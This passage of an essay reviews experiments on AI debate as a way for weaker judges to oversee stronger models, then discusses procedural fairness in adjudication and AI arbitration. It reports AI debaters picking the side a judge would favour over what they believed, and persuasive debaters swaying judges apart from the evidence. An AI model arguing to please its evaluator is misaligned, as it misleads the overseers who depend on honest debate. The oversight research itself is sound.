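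However, the version with only arguments removed both the passages and the check on them, so we can't tell how much the check itself contributed. A cleaner test would give judges the same quotations with and without the labels that show which ones are genuine. Some judges might ignore the labels. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed quotations the program had failed to match, although they were told to trust only verified ones.

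The experiment also tested one AI judge on questions about short stories, where all the relevant facts are in a text that a program can search. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for some mathematical questions, and acknowledge that some of what a model knows may be hard to cite or verify.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, because people have no strong prior views about an obscure science-fiction story. The human judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, heard either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides (debate) or a single adviser (consultancy). Judges were 4–10% more accurate with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

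On the COVID-19 claims, the gain reached 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but was 4.7% for sceptical people who had started with the wrong answer. The difference could be due to chance, but the smaller gain still matters because people who start with the wrong answer are the ones it is most important to persuade.

Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges. Those with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Personas may therefore make models better judges, but they don't make them good substitutes for people in experiments, since the models with personas were eight points more accurate than the people they were supposed to resemble.

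Contested claims also make the score harder to interpret. In the story experiments, anyone who doubted the answer key could check it against the story, but here some of the judges would have disputed the key. The researchers had to decide which claims were true before they could measure whether debate led people to the truth, so the experiment's value depends on how well they made that decision.

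### When the judge can see the whole answer

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges that could see everything that mattered and still miss an error, as someone reading a computer program can miss a bug. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then decided whether it agreed and explained why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. To determine which answers were right, they ran tests on the programs and compared the puzzle answers with the hidden solutions.

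In their version of consultancy, the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic. This version is harder for debate to beat, because the proposer never has to defend an answer it didn't choose.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a judge that approves every answer is 70% accurate when 70 of 100 answers are right, even though it catches no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines how many of the wrong answers a judge catches with how often its objections are justified. They calculated the equivalent score for right answers and averaged the two. The judge in this example scores 0% on wrong answers and 82% on right ones, for an average of 41%.

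The table shows how many percentage points this score changed when a critic joined. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
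| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In both, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic. Since the two problems occurred together, five pairings can't show which mattered more.

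Where debate did help, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. The critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed, rather than making them suspicious of everything.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge's scores did not measurably change, and in the three successful pairings it gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that their AI judges did best after one or two rounds. A designer who only wants a verdict could therefore save money by asking for one answer and one independent critique.

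This evidence may not justify dropping rebuttals from every debate, because these critics were free to agree and had little reason to invent faults.

The judges mostly erred by approving wrong answers, which a rebuttal from the proposer can't correct. A critic that had to win might raise false objections, which the proposer would then need a chance to answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, stopping after one round was a common source of error among the human judges.

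The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the programming problems, which suggests that the critic's independence mattered more than the extra argument.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an earlier round of experiments in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Showing the judge only the answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both participants were wrong, the judge tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and debate made this worse.

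### What sways a judge besides the evidence

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their AI judges. The judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse, and favoured answers in certain positions. They were also overconfident and sometimes believed unverified quotations. The researchers limited the length of arguments and ran each debate twice with the positions swapped. Some judges reversed their verdict after the swap and were more than 98% confident both times.

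Human judges were better at knowing when they might be wrong. They tended to be underconfident in Khan and colleagues' debates. In Michael and colleagues' debates, they were overconfident only near the top of the scale, where judges who were at least 95% sure of their verdict were right 88% of the time.

People still respond to presentation. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in their detective-story debates, that side's chance of winning shifted by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's chance of winning could therefore differ by about 17 points, depending on whether the researchers rewrote its speeches or its opponent's. All four kinds of rewriting had effects in the same direction, but none was statistically clear on its own.

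The judges' overall accuracy is just as worrying. Although they earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit, they were right only about 52% of the time across the two speaking orders, barely better than guessing between the two suspects. The researchers had deliberately made the puzzles hard by choosing the innocent person whom readers most often blamed as the second suspect.

The experiment shows that debaters limited to true facts can still do a lot to persuade people. But nobody judged a story with a single adviser or with none, so the experiment can't show whether debate made people better or worse at finding the culprit.

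Liu and colleagues also asked judges whether they had noticed any bias. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

### Questions with no agreed answer

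All of these experiments used questions with an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, instead used moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They wanted to know whether a model argues better for what it believes. An answer key can't show what a model believes, because a debater assigned the wrong answer may think it is right and therefore not be lying.

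To measure the models' beliefs, Carro and colleagues asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145 of the original 300. The four models debated one another in every combination, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge who disagreed with it and then chose which side to argue. Models tended to choose the side this judge would favour over the one they believed. The description was false, since the real judge had instructions to be objective.

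The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But another AI model, comparing pairs of arguments by the same debater, rated the arguments against the debater's belief as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Judges who reward well-made arguments may therefore not be rewarding sincere ones.

The judge's own beliefs may also explain the link between belief and persuasion. If most models lean the same way on a dilemma, the judge probably does too. A debater would then do better on the side it believes because the judge already leans toward it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's beliefs may have affected its verdicts. They partly addressed the problem by having each model argue both sides, but this can't separate the effect of a debater's sincerity from the effect of arguing a position that every model favors.

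They also compared debates in which both sides speak at once with debates in which they take turns, where the second speaker had a significant advantage. Kovařík and Carey's model of the last word would suggest this, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite with people. The two experiments used different judges and different questions, so a designer can't yet assume that either position is safe. Swapping the speeches in the transcript afterwards doesn't help, because the second speech answers the first, so the designer has to run a new debate.

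### Testing scepticism and fairness

None of these experiments put a burden of proof on one side. The judges chose the answer they thought more likely, so the results don't show what happens when a proponent has to overcome doubt. Elasky and colleagues recorded whether judges checked what they heard, but did not vary how sceptical the judges were. Jin and colleagues' disclosure game gives better evidence about scepticism because it measured how people interpret silence, but it had no opponent.

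Khan and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how a burden of proof would affect verdicts. Human judges of AI debates were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Suppose 1,000 questions produce the same pattern, and one side, the proponent, has the correct answer half the time. If the judge picks the more likely answer, 88% of verdicts are correct, and the 120 mistakes should divide about evenly between the two sides.

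Now suppose the proponent wins only if the judge is at least 75% confident in its answer. The 650 confident verdicts contain 39 mistakes, about 20 in each direction. The other 350 go to the opponent, and about 175 of those are wrong. In total, the judge wrongly grants about 20 claims instead of 60, but wrongly refuses about 195 instead of 60. The stricter rule does less harm only if wrongly granting a claim is more than about three times as bad as wrongly refusing one. This assumes the debaters would argue the same way under the new rule, which an experiment would have to test.

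None of these studies tests fairness directly either. Carro and colleagues come closest, because choosing between keeping a promise and obeying the law requires weighing values. But they measured which side won, and the more persuasive side of a moral dilemma may not be the fair one. Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions than on questions about stories. The experiments also did not measure whether the losing side was satisfied with the procedure, a measure that would make little sense for an AI model arguing an assigned side.

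The detective stories offer some indirect evidence about equal treatment, because rewriting a side's speeches changed its chance of winning even though the facts stayed the same. A contractor who can afford a more skilful advocate than the client can may have a similar advantage, even if every document in the file is genuine.

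## Whether the two sides are treated fairly

Treating both sides fairly is different from reaching the correct verdict or a fair result. In a dispute between a contractor and a client, a judge who tosses a coin treats both alike but gets half her verdicts wrong. If she reads only the contractor's file, she may still find for the correct side, but the client could fairly object that nobody listened to his case. Even a faultless hearing can end with the judge enforcing a contract term that many people think unjust.

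### Four requirements and how to test them

The simplest requirement is that the same rules apply to both sides. A designer can test this by swapping the parties' names in the rulebook and checking whether anything changes. "Each party may speak for ten minutes" passes, and "the contractor speaks last" fails. "The proponent must prove the claim" also passes, although contractors who do extra work before getting paid will nearly always be the proponents and so bear the burden of proof.

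An equal chance to gather and present evidence is a stricter requirement. Both parties may have the right to hire a surveyor, but that right is of little use to a party who can't afford one. The test is to compare what each side could have presented to the judge, given its time, money, skill and access to records.

The two sides run an equal risk of wrongly losing if, across many disputes, good claims fail at the same rate as good defences. A good case is one that would win before a fully informed judge. Measuring these rates requires knowing who was right, so the test needs invented disputes or old ones in which the truth has since come out.

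Finally, each side should get a hearing before an impartial judge, one with no stake in the result who has not already made up her mind. Hearing two advocates may partly offset a judge's prejudice. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), describe an experiment by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. Half the subjects first read a series of cases that made the conduct in question look unlawful. Everyone then heard 25 facts on each side of a new case. The earlier reading affected verdicts less when two people presented the opposing facts than when one person presented all 50.

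### One standard, two risks

Suppose 1,000 contractors claim payment for extra work and half of them are right. Their evidence is strong, middling or weak:

| Contractor's evidence | Contractor is right | Client is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 50 |
| Middling | 150 | 150 |
| Weak | 50 | 300 |

A sceptical judge finds for the contractor only when the evidence is strong. She wrongly rejects 200 of the 500 good claims and 50 of the 500 good defences. A contractor with a good claim therefore has a 40% risk of losing, while a client with a good defence has a 10% risk, even though the judge applies the same standard to everyone.

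She could equalise the risks by tossing a coin whenever the evidence is middling. She would then refuse 125 good claims and reject 125 good defences, so both risks would be 25%. The total number of wrong verdicts would stay at 250, but only because half the claims are good. If the evidence is just as reliable but the share of good claims changes, so does the total:

| Good claims in 1,000 disputes | Wrong verdicts if she requires strong evidence | Wrong verdicts if she equalises the risks |
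|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 250 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 800 | 340 | 250 |

When most claims are bad, giving good claims and good defences the same risk of failing leads to 90 extra wrong verdicts. The strict rule makes 80 mistakes against each side in that case, so a client could correctly say that the errors divide evenly. A contractor could answer, also correctly, that good claims fail four times as often as good defences.

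The coin toss can also give opposite verdicts to two contractors with identical evidence, which seems to violate the first requirement. Splitting the bill in middling cases would avoid that, but then every one of those awards would be half wrong.

A right that both sides hold can also shift risk from one to the other. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which either party may question the other about whether it withheld evidence. In practice, the defendant questions the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof and must therefore present evidence. The defendant's lawyer picks the questions most likely to make the plaintiff look dishonest. In their numerical example, a plaintiff who has disclosed everything fails the cross-examination 44% of the time, and one who is hiding a damaging document fails 85%.

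The plaintiffs who fail are evenly split between those who deserve to win and those who don't. Finding against them therefore corrects as many errors as it creates, so for given evidence the total stays the same, but fewer defendants and more plaintiffs wrongly lose. Both sides also search less for evidence. The plaintiff's chance of finding it falls from 86% to 79%, and the defendant's from 50% to 31%. Fluet and Lanzi find that letting the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions reduces errors for given evidence, although the plaintiff still has less reason to search than with no questioning at all. If an AI debate lets one side interrogate the other, the side under questioning should probably get a turn afterward to repair any damage to its case.

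### When unequal risks are defensible

A criminal trial is the clearest case for unequal risks. A wrongful conviction can imprison an innocent person for years, and the prosecution usually has more money than the defence, as well as the help of the police. Under the threshold formula, a much worse error on one side requires a higher standard of proof, which is meant to make good prosecutions fail more often than good defences.

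A similar argument favors caution before irreversible action. If a town wrongly refuses to demolish a house, it can reconsider next month, but it can't undo a wrongful demolition. However, waiting can also have irreversible effects. A patient who needs treatment now may not benefit from a better-informed decision in a year.

The case against unequal risks is that the savings and the losses go to different people. A contractor who loses a good claim gains nothing when the judge applies the strict standard and rejects other people's false claims. The losses may also fall repeatedly on customers, tenants and employees, who often have to be the proponents because the company, landlord or employer already holds the money. If 40% of their good claims fail because the judge is cautious, they will often go without money they are owed.

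Unequal risks seem easier to defend when the people facing the larger risk could have gathered evidence beforehand, can try again if new evidence appears, or are as likely to be opponents as proponents in their next dispute. The first condition holds for a contractor who could have asked for a text message, but not for a customer whose only proof would be the company's internal log.

### Two partisans, or one partisan and a neutral

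Even equal advocates can change the balance of the evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked down a friend, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the question was whether the stabbing was self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge.

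Some of the students acting as lawyers were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. Others were neutrals, whose instructions were to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers controlled what share of the facts favoured each side. The first number in each pair in the table is the share favouring the partisan. Where both lawyers were partisans or both were neutrals, it is the share favouring the side with the weaker case.

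| Lawyers | Facts they found | Facts the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| Partisan against neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| Partisan against neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Partisan against neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

A partisan facing a neutral gained an advantage whether the partisan's case was weak or strong. Lind and colleagues suggest that this arrangement might suit a society that wants to favour criminal defendants consistently. It is a poor choice for a dispute between equals. Pairing an AI debater trained to win with one trained to inform the judge may give the former the same advantage.

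Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Partisans whose early facts were mostly unfavourable bought about 26 facts on average, while neutrals in the same position bought about 20. The extra searching protects a party whose early evidence was unfavourable by chance, but it hides the strength of the better case if the early evidence was representative.

Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave this way. Each student had only one case, but a busy lawyer with a weak case may settle it and spend the time on a better one. That lawyer would then search less for the weaker party, rather than more.

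### Skill, cost and kind of evidence

Rules that limit debaters to verified facts still favour the more persuasive advocate, as Liu and colleagues' rewritten speeches showed. The cost of verification can also make a debate unfair, though less visibly. Suppose each party in the roof dispute may spend $300 on checks. The contractor has three receipts that cost $20 each to confirm. The client says that the old boards were sound, but proving this requires a $900 laboratory test. The budgets are equal, yet the judge never hears the client's best fact. If she then counts the client's silence as evidence, she may conclude that the boards were rotten, which would penalise the client a second time for being unable to afford the test. She should draw a weaker inference from silence when the missing proof is expensive.

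Some parties have evidence that no checker will pass, however much they spend on verification. A company with automatic logs can document almost everything it did, while a customer who relied on a spoken promise has only a memory of it. Excluding unverified memories applies the same rule to both, but it hurts the customer's case far more. Admitting the customer's account as a claim for the company to rebut would bring their chances closer together, but it would require different rules for each side and would work only for matters the company would normally have recorded.

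### What the usual remedies leave unequal

Michael and colleagues took several precautions in their debates about short stories. They assigned the answers at random, let both debaters read the whole story, and limited each turn to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. In later rounds, the judge saw the speeches only after both were submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have identified them. Even so, an honest debater sometimes lost after missing a useful passage.

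Swapping sides helps to separate a debater's skill from the strength of the case. Suppose a judge puts the contractor's chance of being right at 70% when the stronger AI model argues for the contractor, and at 40% when it argues for the client. The 30-point gap suggests that the verdict depends heavily on who argues. Averaging the two gives 55%, which is a sensible correction if skill matters equally on both sides. But if the contractor's case rests on a technical point that neither model can explain well, the contractor is at a disadvantage in both debates, and averaging doesn't remove it. Swapping also isn't possible when people argue their own disputes.

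Randomizing the speaking order still gives one side the better turn in any given debate. Running the debate in both orders before different judges is fairer, but it costs more.

Shared evidence stops a party from hiding what it has. But 4,000 of the contractor's emails are useful only to a client with the time or software to search them. Sharing can also discourage people from looking for evidence. A contractor who must hand over every test result may decide not to test a board that seems faulty.

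Equal budgets fail when the parties' facts cost different amounts to prove, as in the roof example. Giving the client $900 and the contractor $60 would let both prove their cases, but the contractor might object to the unequal spending. A budget for the hearing also doesn't cover what the parties spent beforehand, such as what a company paid lawyers to draft its standard contract.

### Why people want a say

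Thibaut and Walker thought that people's sense of fairness depends largely on who controls the procedure. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, explains their distinction between decision control, which is power over the outcome, and process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments. Parties in an adversarial court give up decision control but keep process control. In the extreme form of inquisitorial procedure, where a judge does the investigating, they give up both.

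In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, participants stood trial for business espionage under one procedure or the other. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and some didn't know. Both participants and observers favoured the adversarial trial. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports a similar experiment in which 111 male undergraduates faced a charge they knew to be false. They also judged the adversarial procedure fairer.

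Familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference for the adversarial procedure. Students in the United States and England preferred it, but so did students in France and Germany, where judges do most of the questioning. In another experiment, people who did not yet know which side they would be on also preferred it, so they were not simply choosing whatever would help their own case.

But Diamond and Zeisel point out that the inquisitorial trials in these experiments were close to parodies. In real European courts, lawyers propose most of the evidence and can ask questions after the judge has finished. The experiments support the claim that people want a say more strongly than the claim that American courts treat people more fairly than German courts do. The subjects were also students, who may be less willing than other people to let someone else decide.

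People outside the laboratory also want a say. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident suits worth up to $15,000 to a quick, non-binding arbitration hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and more cases ended in some kind of hearing. According to MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, litigants rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money.

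### Expected truth and expected justice

The procedure people find fairest may not be the one they expect to find the truth. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, asked 198 Americans to read about a woman who sued a drug company after its antibiotic apparently made her ill. Half read that the parties would call the witnesses and cross-examine them. The other half read that the judge would do this, and that the parties could ask only minor clarifying questions. Participants then rated the procedure on seven-point scales:

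| Average rating | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.62 | 5.13 |
| Justice | 5.08 | 3.67 |
| Legitimacy | 4.97 | 4.98 |

The justice questions were mainly about whether courts using the procedure would be just and treat people fairly. The legitimacy questions included whether participants would respect and abide by the decisions. The adversarial procedure's lead on justice was nearly three times the inquisitorial procedure's lead on truth, yet people were equally willing to accept decisions from either.

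These ratings measure expectations, and nobody in the study compared verdicts with the facts. In Shin's model, two advocates can be more accurate than an investigating judge. The study's inquisitorial version also gave the parties a smaller role than many real courts do, which may have lowered its justice score.

*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of the truth and justice of an adversarial procedure were highly sensitive to the outcome, while their views of an inquisitorial one were not. A survey of people who have just been through a debate may therefore partly measure who won.

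### Feeling heard without being heard

MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers agreed on a sum without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement, though nothing she said had changed the amount.

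This can work on a larger scale. In a study of civil arbitration in nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). A company could therefore underpay customers and still reduce complaints by giving them a courteous hearing. MacCoun reports that an insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest the results.

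MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it really determines outcomes. This is fairly easy with an AI judge, because a designer can run the same file many times with and without one party's statement. If relevant statements never change a verdict, the parties were allowed to speak without their statements being considered.

The parties can't run this comparison, and they may not notice how much the choice of judge affects the outcome. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a 2026 test by three people from Kleros, an online platform where randomly selected jurors decide disputes. They gave two AI models the same files, instructions and decision rules for 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer three times, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 14 times,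 which was closer to the human jurors' record.

The test had no answer key, so it can't show which model was right. If 14 consumers deserved to win, ChatGPT wrongly ruled against at least 11 of them (79%). If only three deserved to win, Claude wrongly ruled against the company in at least 11 of the other 96 disputes (11%). Either way, when the models disagreed about a case, the consumer would have won with only one of them, despite having the same chance to submit evidence to both.

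Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same verdict as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in 88 disputes. Ten of the 11 changed verdicts favoured the company, raising the company's win rate from 86% to 95%. The new version held consumers to a stricter burden of proof. In one dispute, a customer denied making a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence. Opus 4.7 found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that the company's defence was weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the case. It left the burden on the customer although the company was more likely to hold the login records.

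A company that knows about such leanings can write the model that favors it into its standard contract. Wolters Kluwer proposes approved lists of models, disclosure of the version used, a right to object, and panels of several models. A panel would help if its models lean in different directions. If they all require customers to produce records that only the company keeps, adding more models will make the verdicts more consistent but won't reduce the customers' risk.

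## What must be assumed to call the outcome fair

Two roofers earn $1,000 together. One worked 30 hours and the other 10, but they laid the same number of shingles. The slower roofer asks for $750, and the faster one says they should get $500 each. They go to a judge, who gives both an equal hearing. An assistant has checked the time sheets and counted the shingles, and neither roofer disputes the figures.

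The verdict depends on which fairness standard the judge uses:

| Fairness standard | Slower roofer | Faster roofer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | $750 | $250 | Slower roofer |
| Output | $500 | $500 | Faster roofer |
| Equal shares | $500 | $500 | Faster roofer |
| Half by hours, half by output | $625 | $375 | Tie |

More facts might not help. Suppose a doctor's letter shows that the slower roofer has a bad knee. Someone who wants to reward effort may think the slower roofer deserves even more, but someone who would pay by output has no reason to change the split.

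To get from "the slower roofer won" to "it is fair for the slower roofer to get $750", we have to assume that:

1. The facts the judge admitted are true.
2. They include every fact that matters.
3. The judge applied a fairness standard to them correctly.
4. That standard is the right one for this dispute.
5. The risk of error is acceptable.
6. The debate left out nobody whom the outcome affects.

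If we knew that all the other assumptions were true, there would be no risk of error. Nobody can be certain of them, so the list also includes accepting that risk.

### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the point that no one can derive what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden reads this as the logical claim that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything missing from the premises. "The slower roofer worked 30 of the 40 hours" contains nothing about what anyone ought to get. To conclude that "the slower roofer ought to get $750", the judge has to add a premise such as "people ought to divide their earnings by hours worked".

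The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that this principle is not strictly true. For example, if the slower roofer worked 30 hours, it follows that either the slower roofer worked 30 hours or the judge ought to split the money equally. Pigden answers that an "ought" of this kind gives the judge no guidance, because the argument would be just as valid if we replaced "ought to split the money equally" with "ought to keep the money".

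The judge has to get the fairness standard from somewhere other than the time sheets, but that doesn't make fairness a matter of taste. Pigden points out that nobody can derive a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, yet hedgehogs exist.

A promise might seem to be an exception. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle argued that some facts imply obligations, so that if Smith promised to pay Jones, Smith ought to pay Jones. If the roofers had promised to divide the money by hours, a verified record of the promise might be enough to make $750 fair.

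Pigden discusses Thomson and Thomson's objection to Searle, which is that people ought to keep a promise only if nothing cancels or outweighs it, and deciding whether anything does is a moral judgement. The faster roofer might say that the promise no longer counts because the slower roofer dawdled on purpose. Pigden thinks part of Searle's argument survives, because "if nothing cancels or outweighs the promise, the roofers ought to keep it" is still a moral claim.

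Hare replied that a promise shows only what the rules of promising require. When Carlsen puts Anand in check, Anand ought to get out of check, but only according to the rules of chess. To conclude that the roofers really ought to divide the money by hours, the judge has to assume that people ought to follow the rules of promising. Most people who make agreements already accept this moral premise, so a record of a promise can settle many disputes in practice.

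### Facts, definitions and risks

A genuine time sheet can still record the wrong hours, but the mistake may not change the verdict. If the judge divides by hours and must choose between $750 and $500 for the slower roofer, the slower roofer wins whenever their correct share is above $625. They would still win if they had worked only 17 hours, so the time sheet would have to overstate their hours by more than 13 to change the winner. If the judge divides by output, the hours don't matter. A judge can test each doubtful fact this way and spend her time checking the ones that could change the verdict.

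It is harder to know whether any facts are missing, because the standard determines which facts matter. The bad knee is relevant to someone who rewards effort, and the quality of the shingles to someone who rewards output. The judge can announce her standard first and then ask each roofer for any fact that would change the result. This should bring out provable facts that help one of them, but it won't bring out facts that would hurt both.

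A judge can also choose the right standard and misapply it. Anyone can check that 30 hours is three-quarters of 40, but "hours worked" might or might not include the drive to the site. The roofers could define the term before the debate, which would make the judge's work easier to check. But if one of them lives next door to the site and the other an hour away, they will probably disagree about the definition.

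The person who designed the procedure may accept a risk of error that the roofer who loses a fair share because of it would not. A possible answer is that both roofers could have accepted the risk before the job, when neither knew who would have the better case. This is less convincing when one party can predict which side it will be on, as a company often can in disputes with its customers. The size of the risk also depends on the standard of fairness, because someone who thinks the roofers should be paid by output counts every wrongful award by hours as an error.

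### Cakes, trials and bets

People who can't agree on a standard of fairness may hope to rely on a fair procedure instead. If a fair debate is enough to make its result fair, the judge doesn't have to decide whether hours worked or output matters more.

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) describes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Perfect procedural justice has an independent test of what is fair and a procedure that is sure to pass it. For example, if everyone should get an equal slice of cake, the person who cuts it can take the last slice, and will cut equal slices to avoid getting a small one. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent test but no procedure that is sure to pass it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a careful one sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent test, and the result is fair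 because people reached it by a fair procedure. Rawls's example is a series of bets that people make voluntarily and without cheating, each with an expected gain of zero.

If the roofers have agreed to divide the money by hours, the right answer is $750 before anyone speaks, and the judge may or may not find it, as in a trial. In a simplified model, debate can lead the judge to the right answer every time, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's example, where the contractor named three points and the client could disprove any of them.

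If the roofers can't agree on a standard, they can't solve the problem by treating whatever wins the debate as fair, because the judge would then have no basis for choosing. In a debate, the roofers give reasons why one division is fairer than the other, and those reasons would be pointless if neither division could be fairer until the judge had chosen it. A bet doesn't depend on such reasons. If the roofers take $500 each, then bet $250 on a coin toss and the slower one wins, that roofer has $750, and nobody needs to ask who worked harder.

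Rawls adds that the fair procedure must actually take place. Almost any division of money could have come from a series of fair bets, so the fact that a particular division could have doesn't make it fair. AI makes it easy to predict who would win a debate instead of holding one. An accurate prediction is useful evidence about the right answer if the debate is like a trial, but Rawls's condition would rule out this shortcut if the debate itself is supposed to make the result fair.

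### What the loser agreed to

The bet is fair partly because both roofers agreed to it. They could also agree to accept whatever the judge decides. If the faster roofer then loses, the agreement is a good reason to hand over the money. But people can accept a decision without thinking it is fair, as football players do when they play on after a referee's mistake.

Consent also counts for less when it is hard to refuse. Rawls assumes that people make fair bets freely and under fair conditions. A customer who must accept a company's choice of AI judge to open an account has little freedom, especially if every other company uses a similar contract. The roofers can also consent only for themselves.

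### Hearing the other side

In *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) gives procedure a larger role than most philosophers do. He argues that people will always disagree about what a just distribution is, because they have different ideas of a good life and often define those ideas by rejecting other people's. But almost every society has to settle conflicts without force, so it needs courts, councils and inquiries that weigh opposing arguments. Their detailed rules are accidents of history, but they share the principle *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Hampshire considers a procedure that violates this principle "unjust always and everywhere".

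He compares these institutions to a duel, which, unlike an ambush, can be fair because its rules give both sides an equal opportunity. People have always felt that Pushkin's death in a duel was different from Marlowe's in a pub brawl. But even a perfectly fair duel doesn't show who was right in the quarrel.

Hampshire doesn't claim that a fair hearing makes the outcome fair. He calls poverty alongside great wealth a substantial injustice, and expects conservatives with a different idea of fairness to disagree. He says people who want a particular form of justice will often call the result of a fair contest "a shabby compromise". He also accepts that people may sometimes put other values, such as preserving life or avoiding widespread misery, above fair procedure. On his view, the roofer who loses can admit the hearing was fair and still think the division is unjust.

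The principle of hearing both sides also needs a defence. A ruler who thinks God has already revealed the answer may see no reason to listen to anyone who disputes it. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* argues that Hampshire fails to give the principle a universal foundation, and proposes to base it on procedural equality, which everyone in a conflict of values could be thought to endorse. Even if the roofers endorse procedural equality, the judge must still choose between $750 and $500 after hearing them both.

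### Why not toss a coin?

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund writes about democratic laws, but his main objection also applies to the roofers. If a decision needs only a fair procedure, the roofers could toss a coin between their two proposals. As Estlund puts it, "Nothing could be fairer." If they object that a coin toss takes no account of the hours or the shingles, they want more than equal treatment.

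Holding a debate before a coin toss doesn't solve the problem. Estlund imagines citizens who discuss a question at length and then choose at random among all the options that still have some support. Everyone has had a say, and no view was at a disadvantage for being unpopular, but the discussion has done little to help the better option win. If we prefer a judge who responds to good reasons, we assume that some reasons are better than others whatever she decides, so we need a standard that is independent of her decision.

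The view at the other extreme is that people have to obey a decision only if it is correct. Estlund rejects this too, because almost half the voters might think a law was wrong and conclude that they owed it no obedience. He defends a position in between, which he calls epistemic proceduralism. On this view, a decision is legitimate if the procedure is fair, does better than chance, and is the best available way of finding the right answer. The procedure's accuracy must also be defensible in terms that every reasonable citizen could accept. A person who loses may then have a moral reason to comply while still believing that the decision is wrong.

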